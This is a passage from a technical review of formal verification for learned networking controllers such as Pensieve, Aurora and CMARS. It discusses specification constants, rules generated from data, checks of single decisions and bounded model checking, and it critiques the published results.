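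When a property spans several decisions, the most useful constraint is that each state's history must match the previous state's history, shifted by one step. For Pensieve, Eliyahu and colleagues also require that the number of remaining chunks falls by one with each decision and that the next state's "previous bitrate" input matches the bitrate the model just chose. They deliberately leave the rest of the environment loosely constrained, so their description includes every possible transition and perhaps some impossible ones. Any proof therefore remains valid, but a counterexample may be spurious because it may rely on a transition that cannot happen.

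Adding a false constraint is a worse mistake than leaving out a true one, because the solver will skip states that do occur and may report a proof that does not hold. The automatic method from Dethise and colleagues carries this risk because it derives the constraints from a data set. If an input takes only a few distinct values, the method treats it as discrete. Otherwise, it uses the lowest and highest recorded values as bounds. The proof therefore does not cover a link that is faster than any in the data.

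The method also misses constraints that link several inputs, such as the one between Pensieve's throughputs and download times. This constraint involves the product of two variables, which many solvers cannot handle, so Eliyahu and colleagues fixed one of the two in their queries.

### Hand-written rules and their constants

Experts write most properties, and they must choose numbers to turn a phrase like "excellent network conditions" into a formula. For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues defined these conditions as a latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01, a latency gradient between −0.01 and 0.01, and a sending ratio of exactly 1, in all ten slices of history. They call such constants "somewhat arbitrary".

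These choices determine what a proof covers. On a link with a minimum delay of 10 ms, a ratio of 1.01 allows 0.1 ms of extra delay. Small variations in timing can push a sender outside that range, where the property no longer applies, even though an engineer would still call the conditions excellent.

Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, measured how often these conditions arise. They converted the rules for Aurora into rules about single decisions and checked them against logs of two conventional controllers, CUBIC and BBR. In the test logs, the rules applied to 7% of CUBIC's decisions and 1% of BBR's. Where they applied, CUBIC complied 42% of the time and BBR 38%. Those compliance rates exaggerate the problem because some of the original rules concern eventual behaviour, so a sender that waited briefly before speeding up would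 satisfy the original rule but break the converted one. The low coverage is more likely to reflect a real limitation of the rules.

One remedy is to compute the constant instead of assuming it. Dethise and colleagues do this for robustness by searching for the smallest ε that changes a decision, to a precision of 0.001. An operator could similarly widen the latency range step by step until the property fails, then judge whether the widest range for which it held is wide enough. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest varying the constants in this way, though they would prefer a method that infers the limits automatically.

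### When an intuitive rule is wrong

A rule can also require the wrong behaviour. Another Aurora rule requires the sender to slow down when delay stays close to its minimum but the sending ratio is at least 2, meaning that at least half the packets are lost. Eliyahu and colleagues have in mind a link with a shallow buffer, where the queue is too short to add much delay and the link discards the excess. But a radio link that loses half its packets at random would produce the same measurements, and slowing down there would only reduce the number of packets that get through. A controller that correctly recognised random loss and held its rate would therefore fail the check.

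The strength of this objection depends on the threshold. Random loss of 50% through ten slices in a row should be rare, so congestion is probably the better explanation at the threshold Eliyahu and colleagues chose. An operator may also prefer to slow down when in doubt, because slowing down needlessly reduces one sender's throughput, while failing to slow down on a congested link harms everyone using it. But if the operator lowered the threshold to 1% loss to cover more cases, the rule would require the same behaviour that makes CUBIC leave lossy links idle.

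The monotonicity rule "higher loss does not raise the rate" avoids most of this problem, since a sender can satisfy it by keeping its rate constant. A more precise rule would require a slowdown only when loss has risen along with the sending rate, as congestion loss does. This rule is harder to write and check because it depends on the rate over several slices.

### Generating rules from data

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, propose to generate specifications from a data set of inputs and correct outputs. Their method has four steps:

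1. Train a decision tree on the data. The tree repeatedly splits the data at a threshold on one input, choosing the split that makes the outputs on each side as similar as possible.
2. Turn each final group into a box. The thresholds on the way to that group give a lower or upper limit for some of the inputs, and the box becomes the condition pre.
3. Derive post from the data in the box. For labels, it is the most common label. For numbers, it is the average plus or minus one standard deviation.
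4. Compute a statistical lower bound on each rule's accuracy.

The rules were tested on data that the tree had not seen. Precision is the share of covered points whose correct output satisfies the rules. Recall is the number of points that satisfy the rules, divided by that number plus the number of points that no rule covers. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Task (number of inputs) | Source of rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
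|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting throughput (4) | Experts | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| | Uniform grid | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| | AutoSpec | 71.9% | 99.97% | 83.6% |
| Detecting intrusions (78) | Clustering | 89.0% | 99.0% | 93.7% |
| | AutoSpec | 99.96% | 100% | 99.98% |
| Choosing a radio beam (4,096) | Clustering | 38.1% | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| | AutoSpec | 43.2% | 100% | 60.4% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise that AutoSpec scores higher on F1 than rules written by experts. The experts' rules described trends in the last four throughput values, such as "if throughput has risen steadily, it will keep rising", and covered fewer than half the test points. A plain grid, which cuts every input into ten equal parts, scored even higher than AutoSpec on this task. But the number of cells in the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and it produced nothing within six hours on the other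 two tasks.

F1 is also a doubtful measure for rules that a model must obey. Jin and colleagues compare the rules with correct outputs, so a precision of 71.9% means that a perfect predictor would break AutoSpec's rules on 28% of the points they cover, compared with about 10% for the experts' rules. A failed check against AutoSpec's rules is therefore weaker evidence of a fault. Correct outputs are likely to break these rules because AutoSpec's numerical ranges extend one standard deviation from the average, and about 32% of values in a bell curve lie outside that range.

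The statistical bound offers little protection. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over N independent samples is likely to differ from the true value. With 95% confidence, a rule's true accuracy is at least its measured accuracy minus √(ln 20 / 2N), or 0.55 percentage points for 50,000 samples. But the calculation counts every point outside the rule's box as correct. A rule that covers 1% of the data and is wrong half the time therefore has a measured accuracy of 99.5%, and the method certifies it as at least 98.9% accurate. This is how AutoSpec's rules for radio beams could all pass the test of their certified accuracy with a precision of 43%. The inequality also assumes that the rule is chosen before the samples are drawn, but AutoSpec uses the same data to build and certify the rule.

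### Rules that inherit errors

Generated rules can reproduce errors in the data they come from, as the toy controller shows. Suppose an operator logs the faulty version's decisions and fits a decision tree to them. The tree will produce three rules: speed up below 15% loss, slow down between 15% and 90%, and speed up above 90%. The faulty controller satisfies all three rules, but the repaired one violates the third.

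Jin and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest keeping only rules that score well in evaluation. This filter removes rules that fit random noise in the training data, but it would not remove the third toy rule, because test data from the same controller contain the same mistake. AutoSpec's near-perfect score on intrusion detection likewise measures agreement with the data set's labels, whether or not those labels are right.

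Sending rates have no such labels, so Chaudhary and colleagues take their examples from conventional algorithms that engineers already trust. Their method, SpecTRA, is therefore a looser form of agreement with a baseline. They work from logs because a congestion controller can run to thousands of lines of low-level code, which would be laborious to translate for a solver. SpecTRA divides the input space into small regions and keeps those where every reference algorithm made enough decisions. It then discards regions where the algorithms together produced every possible output, since these would not rule out any output. It groups neighbouring regions that have similar outputs and draws a box around each group. Within each box, a model may produce any output that at least one of the algorithms produced there.

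Deriving rules from two algorithms reduces the chance of copying one algorithm's quirks, but it can leave very little to check. From the logs of CUBIC and BBR, SpecTRA produced a single rule for Aurora: within a large box of inputs, the sender may speed up or slow down but may not leave its rate unchanged. Aurora's output varies continuously with its inputs, so it cannot change sign without passing through zero, where the rate stays the same. Aurora can therefore satisfy the rule only by speeding up everywhere in the box or slowing down everywhere in it. The box includes both an idle link and one that loses over 90% of its packets, so every sensible version of Aurora must fail. CUBIC and BBR themselves violated the rule in about a fifth of the test decisions it covered.

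The method did better for Pensieve, where it produced 30 rules from two older bitrate algorithms. One rule allows only 300 or 750 kbps when the buffer holds four to five seconds of video and recent downloads were slow, which is sensible. Another forbids 300 kbps when the buffer holds 10.9 to 12.3 seconds and the last chunk took between 4.1 and 7.9 seconds to arrive, with similar limits on the two chunks before it. That is reasonable if the last chunk was large. But if it was a 300 kbps chunk that took 7.9 seconds, the link carried only about 0.15 Mbps. At that speed, the next chunk would take almost 20 seconds at 750 kbps, and the video would stall. The rule leaves out the size of the last chunk, perhaps because this combination seldom came up in the logs. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their specifications as guidance, not strict requirements, and an engineer would need to review each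 one before treating a violation as a fault.

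## What do checks of single decisions find?

The check that needs the least computation covers one decision and ignores its effect on later measurements. Its query needs only one copy of the model, or two if the property compares decisions. Researchers have used such checks to prove some useful facts about Pensieve, and to find a radio policy whose output changes by most of its range when its measurements change very slightly. Many of the proofs cover less than a reader would expect from their headline figures.

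### The smallest change that alters a bitrate

Dethise and colleagues did the early work on a Pensieve model with about 110,000 trainable parameters. For each of two states, they searched for the smallest input perturbation ε, expressed as a fraction of each input's valid range, that changes the top-scoring bitrate. They made up the first state, in which throughput is constant and the buffer holds an average amount of video, so an engineer knows what the model should do. In the second, taken from a test data set, the model gives high probability to several bitrates.

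| Inputs that may change | Smallest ε, made-up state | Smallest ε, recorded state |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| All throughputs and download times | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| All throughputs | 0.288 | 0.085 |
| Latest throughput and download time | 0.342 | 0.104 |
| Buffer, chunk sizes and chunks left | 0.329 | 0.135 |
| Buffer only | 0.335 | 0.140 |

If every measurement is wrong by less than 4% of its range, the decision stays the same in both states. To change the decision, an attacker who can alter only the buffer reading needs a shift three to four times as large as an attacker who can alter every measurement. The decision is easier to change in the recorded state because that state lies close to a point where the model switches bitrates. The figures don't show whether the switch is to a neighbouring bitrate or a distant one.

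For the previous bitrate alone, Dethise and colleagues report figures of 0.331, which they explain as a change from 1850 to 300 kbps, and 0.056, which they explain as a change from 1850 to 1200 kbps. The first change is 2.4 times the second, but the first figure is 5.9 times the second, so at least one of these explanations must be wrong.

Each search took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes, including repeated calls to the solver.

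### Missing measurements

A second set of checks let some inputs take any valid value, as if the measurement had failed. In the recorded state, wrong throughputs, wrong download times or a wrong previous bitrate could each change the decision. In the made-up state, no value of a single throughput reading changed the decision, and neither did any combination of the four latest download times.

With four download times free to vary, the solver proved the result in about seven seconds. With all eight free, it ran for an hour without finding a proof or a counterexample. Doubling the number of free inputs increased the running time at least 490-fold, so these checks can abruptly become impractical as more inputs are freed.

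An operator who worries about two sensors failing together also has to check them together, because separate checks can miss the effect of changing both inputs. In the made-up state, neither the latest download time nor the latest throughput can change the decision by itself (assuming this throughput is the single reading Dethise and colleagues tested). But the first table shows that shifting both by 34% of their ranges does change it.

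The chunk sizes did not affect the model's choice in either state. It would make the same choice even if the input listed the next 750 kbps chunk as being as large as the 4300 kbps one. Dethise and colleagues count this as resilience to bad data, but it could equally be a weakness, because the real size of a chunk determines how long it takes to download, and a scene with a lot of motion can be much larger than its nominal bitrate implies.

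### A bitrate that Pensieve passes over

Earlier studies found in recorded sessions that Pensieve hardly ever picked certain bitrates, even when conditions seemed ideal for them. Recorded sessions alone, however many, could not settle whether it ever would. Dethise and colleagues therefore used the solver to search for any state in which one of these bitrates, 1200 kbps, has the highest score.

They began with conditions that should favour it: a constant throughput of 1200 kbps, a previous bitrate of 1200 kbps and a moderately full buffer. The solver found no such state. They then dropped as many conditions as they could while keeping the proof, and needed only the condition that the last four throughput readings are all 1200 kbps. The proof holds for any values of the other 21 inputs.

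The paper's introduction states the result more broadly, as a proof that no input makes 1200 kbps the most likely choice. The experiment does not establish that, because it leaves open whether 1200 kbps is the most likely choice when throughput is, say, 1500 kbps, or when it varies from chunk to chunk.

On a steady 1200 kbps link, a player that fetches 1200 kbps chunks uses the whole link and keeps its buffer level. A player that always takes Pensieve's top-scoring bitrate would have to choose 750 kbps, or go higher and drain the buffer. Dethise and colleagues note that Pensieve sometimes selects 1200 kbps, but only because it picks a bitrate at random according to the probabilities. The fault somewhat reduces picture quality and is unlikely to cause a serious failure.

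The same tool can draw an exact map of the model's decisions over two inputs, with the other 23 held at typical values. Each solution from the solver fixes which ReLUs are active. The model is linear within that pattern, so the tool can calculate the border between two bitrates as a straight line. On the maps for throughput and buffer level, a band separates the areas where the model picks 300 kbps and 750 kbps. Inside the band, the model repeats its previous choice, which prevents the picture from flickering between two qualities. With six seconds of video in the buffer and throughput below 1250 kbps, the model always picks 300 kbps, so the buffer can refill.

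### An approximated model

Dethise and colleagues also tried their method on RL-Cache, a policy that decides whether a server in a content delivery network should store a copy of an object. Its units use the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals v when the input v is positive and α(eᵛ − 1) otherwise. A mixed-integer program cannot represent that curve exactly, so they replaced it with a shifted ReLU, which equals v when v is above −1 and −1 otherwise. With α = 1, the two functions differ most at v = −1, by 0.37.

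They report that the approximation error was generally negligible and did not change the output. But the solver is meant to find rare inputs on which the model fails, and the approximation could hide one. A proof about the approximate model is therefore only evidence about the real one. They suggest approximating the curve with more straight pieces, which would reduce the error but slow the solver. To rule out hidden failures, the encoding would need lines guaranteed to enclose the curve. The RL-Cache experiment used only generic test queries, so it shows that the encoding runs, but not whether the policy caches sensibly.

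### Were earlier checks limited to fixed points?

Zangooei and colleagues built diffRL to go beyond checks of this kind. They say that all earlier checks of learned policies in this field tested "point properties", in which the state and the expected action are fixed constants, perhaps with a small box around the state.

That description fits the perturbation checks above. It also seems to fit UINT, a framework for verifying and interpreting learned networking systems that Huang, Lin and colleagues published in 2023. According to Zangooei and colleagues, UINT checks local robustness around concrete pairs of inputs and outputs. The description fits some other early work fairly well too. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues checked whether a job scheduler waits when its machines are fully busy and five small jobs are in the queue. They encoded the jobs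 and the backlog by setting the corresponding inputs to fixed values.

However, the claim is too strong as a description of all work before 2026. The proof about 1200 kbps fixes four inputs and leaves 21 free. Eliyahu and colleagues aimed to check what they call non-local properties, and their "excellent conditions" for Aurora allow narrow ranges of latency ratios and gradients that still contain infinitely many states.

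Earlier checks specified the acceptable action. An engineer who writes "in these conditions, speed up" has to know the right action, which is obvious only at the extremes, when a link is idle or collapsing. In between, nobody can say whether a sender should raise its rate by 1% or 2%, but an engineer can still say that it shouldn't slow down in response to more packets getting through. diffRL checks properties of this second kind, which specify a direction rather than a correct action. This makes it possible to check the middle of the operating range, where a sender spends most of its time.

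### How diffRL compares two decisions

In diffRL's paired copies of the model, the solver can set both the state x and the shift s. For a policy with a single numerical output, such as Aurora, comparing the two outputs takes one linear inequality, which fits into one query.

Policies that choose from a list are more awkward. Their decision is whichever option has the highest score, and "highest" is not a linear function. When the state is fixed, the winner is known and the difficulty disappears. When the state is free, any option might win in either copy. Writing one query per forbidden pair of options gets round this by naming the winners in advance. For the pair (i, j), the solver looks for an x and an s within their limits such that

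Lₜ(x) ≤ Lᵢ(x) and Lₜ(x + s) ≤ Lⱼ(x + s) for every option t,

where Lₜ is the score of option t. These are ordinary linear inequalities between outputs, which existing solvers accept.

The split misses no violations, because every violation has a winner in each copy, and one of the queries checks for that pair of winners, which is on the forbidden list. Conversely, a solution to any query is a violation. The only exception is an exact tie, which the inequalities count as a win for both options even if the real system would break the tie differently.

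The number of queries depends on how many options there are and how large a change the property forbids. If M options lie in order and the property forbids moving m or more levels in one direction, each pair of options at least m levels apart needs one query. M − m pairs are exactly m levels apart, M − m − 1 are m + 1 levels apart, and so on down to a single pair, for a total of (M − m)(M − m + 1)/2. For Pensieve's six bitrates, forbidding moves of three or more levels takes 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 queries. For a policy with 30 options, forbidding moves of 16 or more levels takes 105.

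Checking a property that forbids even a one-level move would take 15 queries for Pensieve and 435 for the larger policy. That is more work but hardly prohibitive, so the number of queries alone does not justify the generous tolerances in the published checks.

Checking robustness means checking for changes of decision in both directions, which doubles the number of queries. Much of that extra work looks avoidable. If a shift s changes the decision from option 3 to option 29, then applying −s to the shifted state changes it back. The two queries can have different answers only when the shifted state lies outside the operating range.

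### Pensieve over wide ranges

Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, one with 128-unit layers and about 103,000 parameters, the other with 64-unit layers and about 27,000. Two coupled copies of the larger version contain 1,792 ReLUs. They checked whether higher throughput or a fuller buffer could lower the bitrate, and whether small errors in all the inputs could change it much. Input shifts were at most 0.01, a change of three bitrate levels counted as a violation, and each query had a 600-second time limit.

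About 45% fewer queries on the throughput property went unresolved for the smaller model, although both models earned nearly the same reward throughout training. An operator who plans to verify a model should therefore try a smaller one first. This comparison covers only two models on one task, and a harder task might need the wider model.

They also checked snapshots of each model, from random initial weights to 150,000 training steps. In the larger model, early snapshots violated the throughput property more often and later ones satisfied more of the queries, so training made the policy behave more sensibly even though it wasn't explicitly trained to do so. A few violations remained at the end, and some queries that were safe at one snapshot failed at a later one.

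The other two properties also failed. Zangooei and colleagues counted at least one violation of the buffer property in the final snapshot of each version, even with the range of every input cut to 80%. Somewhere in those ranges, adding a little video to the buffer makes the model lower the quality by three levels or more. Wider ranges that contain these would include the same counterexamples, so the property would fail there too.

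Some of these counterexamples may be unrealistic, because diffRL lets every input vary independently within its limits unless the user adds constraints. Zangooei and colleagues propose tightening the limits to rule these out, so someone has to inspect each violation before calling it a fault.

### Jumps in radio allocation

The most striking failures came from CMARS, a policy for mobile networks that Zangooei and other colleagues had built earlier. A mobile operator can divide its radio capacity into slices, each serving a group of users with an agreed level of service. CMARS decides how many blocks of radio capacity a slice gets. Its 19 inputs, scaled from 0 to 1, describe signal quality, available capacity, recent breaches of the service agreement and demand from other slices.

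The checks covered robustness and two monotonicity properties. The first monotonicity property is that more demand from other slices should not raise a slice's allocation. The second is that a worse signal should not lower it, because a slice with poor reception needs more blocks to carry the same traffic. A violation of either was a move in the wrong direction of 8 levels in the models with 15 possible allocations, or 16 levels in those with 30. For robustness, the table gives the result from whichever solver resolved the most queries.

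| CMARS model | Queries | Proved safe | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, 15 allocations | 56 | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| Two hidden layers, 30 allocations | 210 | 208 | 2 | 0 |
| Three hidden layers, 15 allocations | 56 | 0 | 41 | 15 |
| Three hidden layers, 30 allocations | 210 | 189 | 4 | 17 |

A property holds only if all of its queries are safe, so all four models fail robustness and both monotonicity properties. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Zangooei and colleagues' statement that the models with 30 allocations "mostly behave reliably". The score of 208 out of 210 means that 208 particular pairs of allocations can never occur together, while the remaining two can, in a set of states that may be tiny or large. It does not mean that the model is robust 99% of the time.

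In one counterexample, the system has little traffic, few active devices and no recent breaches of the agreement. The policy gives the slice 3 units, but changing each input by at most 0.001 raises the allocation to 29. No real measurement of traffic or signal quality is accurate to a thousandth of its range, so noise alone could trigger the jump and give an almost idle slice nearly all the capacity.

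In another case, queues are about half full, many devices are active and the slice has recently missed its targets. A small shift cuts the slice's allocation from 9 units to 1. This is arguably the worse failure, because it takes resources from users who are already getting poor service.

CMARS can make jumps like these because it scores each allocation separately, and nothing in its structure makes neighbouring allocations score alike. If 3 units and 29 units have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order. The second counterexample involves more than a near-tie, because the score for 9 units fell from 0.705 to −0.018 after shifts of at most 0.01, which shows that the model's scores are very steep there. A policy with one numerical output cannot jump in this way, although its output can still rise or fall steeply.

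It is unknown how often a live system would encounter such states. Zangooei and colleagues plausibly argue that ordinary evaluation would be unlikely to expose them, but they report no comparison with random testing. They mention a 2022 proposal by Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues to sample many states, check local robustness at each, and report the share that pass. This would give a rough estimate of the frequency if the sample resembles real traffic, but no guarantee about states outside the regions checked.

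The results depended heavily on the solver. On the three-layer model with 15 allocations, Marabou found 41 robustness violations, a mixed-integer solver found 24, and alpha-beta-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the annual verification competition, found 17. On the two-layer models, only the mixed-integer solver answered every query.

### When Aurora reverses direction

Aurora violates a property if it would speed up in one state but slow down in a second state where more packets get through, delay is lower, or all nine inputs have shifted slightly (again by at most 0.01). For these slight shifts, the robustness property also forbids the opposite change, from slowing down to speeding up.

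Aurora's output is the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, from which the sender draws its action. Zangooei and colleagues wanted to ignore reversals that the random draw would swamp, so they required the first mean to be at least μ and the second at most −μ, with μ = σ/2 = 0.25. They put the resulting chance of a positive action followed by a negative one at about 40%. Their own formula gives a higher figure. With Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, the chance is

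Φ(μ/σ)² = Φ(0.5)² = 0.691² ≈ 0.48.

This is a minimum, because a reversal becomes more likely as the means move further apart. For comparison, if both means were zero, the random draw alone would produce that sequence 25% of the time.

In practice the size of the reversal may matter more than its probability. If the sender uses the mean instead of a random draw, which Zangooei and colleagues say is common once a policy is in service, the direction reverses every time. But a mean of 0.25 raises the sending rate by only 0.6%, and a mean of −0.25 lowers it by about as much. A violation that barely meets the threshold would therefore be hardly noticeable in a single decision, and far less alarming than the CMARS counterexamples.

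All three solvers proved all three properties over 70% of each input's range. Over the full range, the mixed-integer solver found violations of all three properties, and the other two solvers timed out.

### What "70% coverage" leaves out

A result of "safe at 70%" does not guarantee safety in most conditions, because the percentage applies to each input separately. The proof covers a state only if every input lies in the permitted part of its range, so the shares multiply. With nine inputs, the proof covers 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the possible combinations.

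| Share of each input's range | Share of all combinations, 9 inputs (Aurora) | Share of all combinations, 25 inputs (Pensieve) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0% | 0.0003% |
| 70% | 4.0% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 39% | 7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share of the state space that a proof covers is a poor guide to the proof's importance, because real states cluster in a small part of that space. A proof for 4% of the combinations would be excellent if that 4% contained nearly all real traffic. The problem is that diffRL keeps the middle of each range. In a footnote on Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues explain that 60% coverage leaves out the lowest and highest fifths of each range.

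If they did the same for Aurora, 70% coverage leaves out the lowest and highest 15% of every input's range. One input is the share of packets that the receiver acknowledges. If its range runs from 0 to 1, the proof applies only to senders that have lost between 15% and 85% of their packets in each of the last three time slices. A healthy link loses almost none, so the proof would not cover ordinary operation. Nor would it cover a latency ratio close to 1, which means nearly empty queues.

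Pensieve has a similar problem. The buffer property matters most when the buffer is almost empty and the video is about to stall, but 80% coverage leaves out the lowest tenth of the buffer's range. And if the previous bitrate runs from 300 to 4300 kbps, the middle 80% excludes both extremes, so the proofs don't cover a player that has just fetched a chunk at the lowest or highest quality.

The Aurora violations at full range are just as hard to interpret. Because the properties hold in the middle of the input ranges, each counterexample must have at least one input in the outer part of its range. It could represent a healthy link, which would be a serious finding, or a combination of extreme readings that will never occur in practice. Zangooei and colleagues do not describe these counterexamples, so we cannot tell which.

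An operator could avoid the difficulty by choosing ranges from traffic records instead of trimming both ends equally. For Aurora, this might mean loss from 0 to 10% and latency ratios from 1 to 2. These ranges would still be narrow enough to keep the solver fast, but they would contain the states that occur in practice. A second query could cover heavy loss.

### Explanation by decision trees

Another way to handle an opaque model is to replace it with one that people can read. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, which trains a decision tree to imitate the model. An engineer can follow the tree's thresholds from a state to a bitrate to see why the tree chose it.

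However, the tree only approximates the original model, so a property that holds for the tree may fail for the model. Zangooei and colleagues cite a faithfulness of 84%, which leaves roughly one decision in six unexplained or explained wrongly. Such gaps are to be expected because, as Dethise and colleagues explain, the imitation has fewer parameters than the original and generally cannot match its complexity. An agreement score is also a poor measure of accuracy in rare states, because a tree that copied the policy perfectly in common conditions but missed a jump like the one in CMARS would still score almost perfectly.

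Explanation and verification work well together, since explanation can suggest which properties to check, particularly when nobody has thought of the relevant one in advance. For example, Metis was one of the studies that found that Pensieve neglects certain bitrates, and a solver then proved a precise version of that observation.

An operator could also deploy the tree in place of the neural network. The tree's decision is constant within each box of inputs, so an output bound can be checked by going through the boxes that overlap the relevant input range. This requires no solver that handles ReLUs, and the result applies directly to the deployed system because the tree itself is what was checked. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends on how much performance the operator loses. An 84% match does not measure that loss, since the tree's decision may be the better one in some of the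 cases where the two differ.

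## How is behaviour over many decisions checked?

A bad decision does lasting harm only if the system can reach the state that triggers it and later decisions fail to repair the damage. Checking a single decision cannot establish whether either condition holds.

The toy congestion controller illustrates both points. Suppose it is the only sender on a link with a capacity of 10. At a sending rate r, the link loses a share x = max(0, 1 − 10/r) of the traffic, and the next rate is r(1 + y). Putting in the controller's formula for y gives

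- next rate = 1.3r, if r is at most 10;
- next rate = 20 − 0.7r, if r is between 10 and 16.7;
- next rate = 1.1r − 10, if r is above 16.7.

At a rate of 50, loss is 80% and the controller cuts the rate to 45, then keeps cutting until it settles near 11.8. At a rate of 200, loss is 95% and the controller raises the rate to 210, then 221, then 233. The boundary between recovery and runaway is a rate of 100, and the rate's distance from it grows by 10% with every decision.

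A sender that starts at 10 or below never comes close to that boundary, because its rate cannot exceed 13. The fault at 95% loss is therefore harmless as long as capacity stays constant. But if capacity drops from 10 to 1 while the sender is at 11.8, loss jumps to 91.5% and the controller starts to speed up. After 42 decisions its rate passes 100, and it would then keep climbing even if capacity returned to 10.

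Orca, a learned controller that periodically adjusts how much data CUBIC allows in transit, can also keep itself in a bad state through its own decisions. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, ran Orca on an artificial link with varying bandwidth. About 17 seconds into the run, delays were low and CUBIC proposed a limit above 100, but Orca kept cutting it to below 50 and left the link underused for a long time. Orca's rate stayed too low, whereas the toy controller's rate keeps rising.

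Conversely, a decision that is harmless once can be serious when repeated, as when a video player fetches every chunk of a video at the lowest quality. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate.

### Bounded model checking

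To check runs of decisions, Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL. It follows Verily, an earlier tool from Kazak and colleagues. A user of whiRL supplies the model and describes the system around it with four ingredients:

- the states, which are the possible inputs to the model;
- the initial states, for which I(x) is true;
- a transition relation T(x, x′), which is true if state x′ can follow state x;
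- the bad states B(x) for a safety property, or the good states G(x) for a liveness property.

Bounded model checking looks for a violation among runs of limited length. For a safety property, the solver searches for states x₁, …, xₖ such that

I(x₁) holds, T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) holds for every i < k, and B(xᵢ) holds for at least one i.

For a liveness property, it searches for a run that loops without reaching a good state:

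I(x₁) holds, T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) holds for every i < k, G(xᵢ) holds for no i, and xₖ = xᵢ for some i < k.

Such a run could repeat the loop forever. Bounded liveness drops the loop and requires only that no state from some chosen step l up to step k is good.

whiRL turns each search into one verification query by placing k copies of the model side by side. The first copy receives an initial state, and T links each copy's input to the input and output of the copy before it. The solver Marabou then treats the whole arrangement as a single large model. With n ReLUs in the original, the worst case grows from 2ⁿ combinations to 2ᵏⁿ. For a version of Aurora with 48 units, eight copies contain 384 units and about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ combinations, so Eliyahu and colleagues start with a small k and raise it as time allows.

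If the search finds no violation, a longer run may still contain one. A search for loops can also miss liveness violations because, as Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, a run can avoid good states for ever without repeating any state exactly. This could easily happen to a real sender, since delay and loss vary continuously.

### Describing the rest of the system

A whiRL query contains the exact model but only a rough description of the link. For Aurora, the transition relation shifts the history by one slice and leaves the new measurements almost unconstrained, so loss can jump from zero to 90% between two slices. This over-approximation, like the loose description of Pensieve's surroundings, keeps proofs valid but can produce spurious counterexamples.

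The choice of T can decide the result. For the toy controller on a link with a constant capacity of 10, an exact T gives no violation from any starting rate up to 10, however large k is. If T allows any loss rate to follow any other, the solver finds a violation at k = 2, where loss is zero in one state and 95% in the next. Whether that counterexample is spurious depends on the link, because it requires capacity to fall by at least 93.5%, which is implausible on a healthy wired connection but less so on a radio link.

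Eliyahu and colleagues treat every possible input as an initial state for Aurora, because a route change or a new sender can put a connection in almost any condition. This is cautious, but it means that longer runs add nothing to a safety check, because any bad state is already a violating run of length one.

### Aurora's four properties

The results below apply to variants of the published systems. Besides the ReLU version of Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues trained versions of Pensieve and the job scheduler DeepRM that choose deterministically instead of at random. They warn that the negative results also depend on the training data and the length of training, and that some of the real systems have hand-written checks that override unreasonable decisions.

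As before, "excellent conditions" means low delay and no loss, and "heavy loss" means low delay with at least half the packets lost.

| Property of Aurora | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In excellent conditions, it eventually changes its rate | Liveness | No violation up to k = 10 |
| 2. In excellent conditions, it eventually raises its rate | Liveness | Violated at k = 2 |
| 3. Under heavy loss, it lowers its rate | Safety | Violated at k = 1 |
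| 4. Under heavy loss, it eventually lowers its rate | Liveness | No violation up to k = 8; no answer for k = 9 or 10 |

The failure of property 2 is the most serious. In the counterexample, Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there, even though conditions remain excellent throughout. This run is probably not spurious, because sending less on an idle link leaves the link idle and the measurements excellent. Aurora's inputs do not include its sending rate, so the same state can recur while the rate keeps falling.

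Property 1 rules out very little. Even a sender that always slows down satisfies it, because its rate changes. Kazak and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for Custard, a congestion controller from Aurora's developers. They searched for a steady, lossless state in which Custard would leave its rate unchanged and so see the same state again, and found none. If Custard has one continuous output, as Aurora does, then by the same reasoning as for SpecTRA's rule, it must either speed up in all of these steady states or slow down in all of them, and only one of those would be acceptable.

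In the counterexample to property 3, loss is high and fluctuating, and Aurora outputs exactly 0, which narrowly violates the requirement that the output be negative. A solver stops at the first violation it finds, so the result does not show how badly the model can behave under heavy loss. Property 4 held for loops of up to eight states, the most the solver could check, so none of these loops keeps Aurora from slowing down.

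The running time for property 4 rises quickly with k. The solver took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k from 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. For k = 9, it had returned no answer after 24 hours.

Eliyahu and colleagues also ran the checks during training. Properties 1 and 4 held after the first of seven training episodes, while properties 2 and 3 failed at every stage. More training of the same kind would probably not have helped. They suspect the cause is the reward, which penalises some kinds of failure so heavily that the model learns to avoid those first and may never learn to avoid the others.

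### Pensieve and DeepRM

A Pensieve run starts at the beginning of a short video, with one chunk already downloaded at the second-lowest quality. Eliyahu and colleagues checked two bounded liveness properties for every k from 2 to 8. The model should eventually leave the lowest quality when downloads are fast, and should eventually choose it when downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty.

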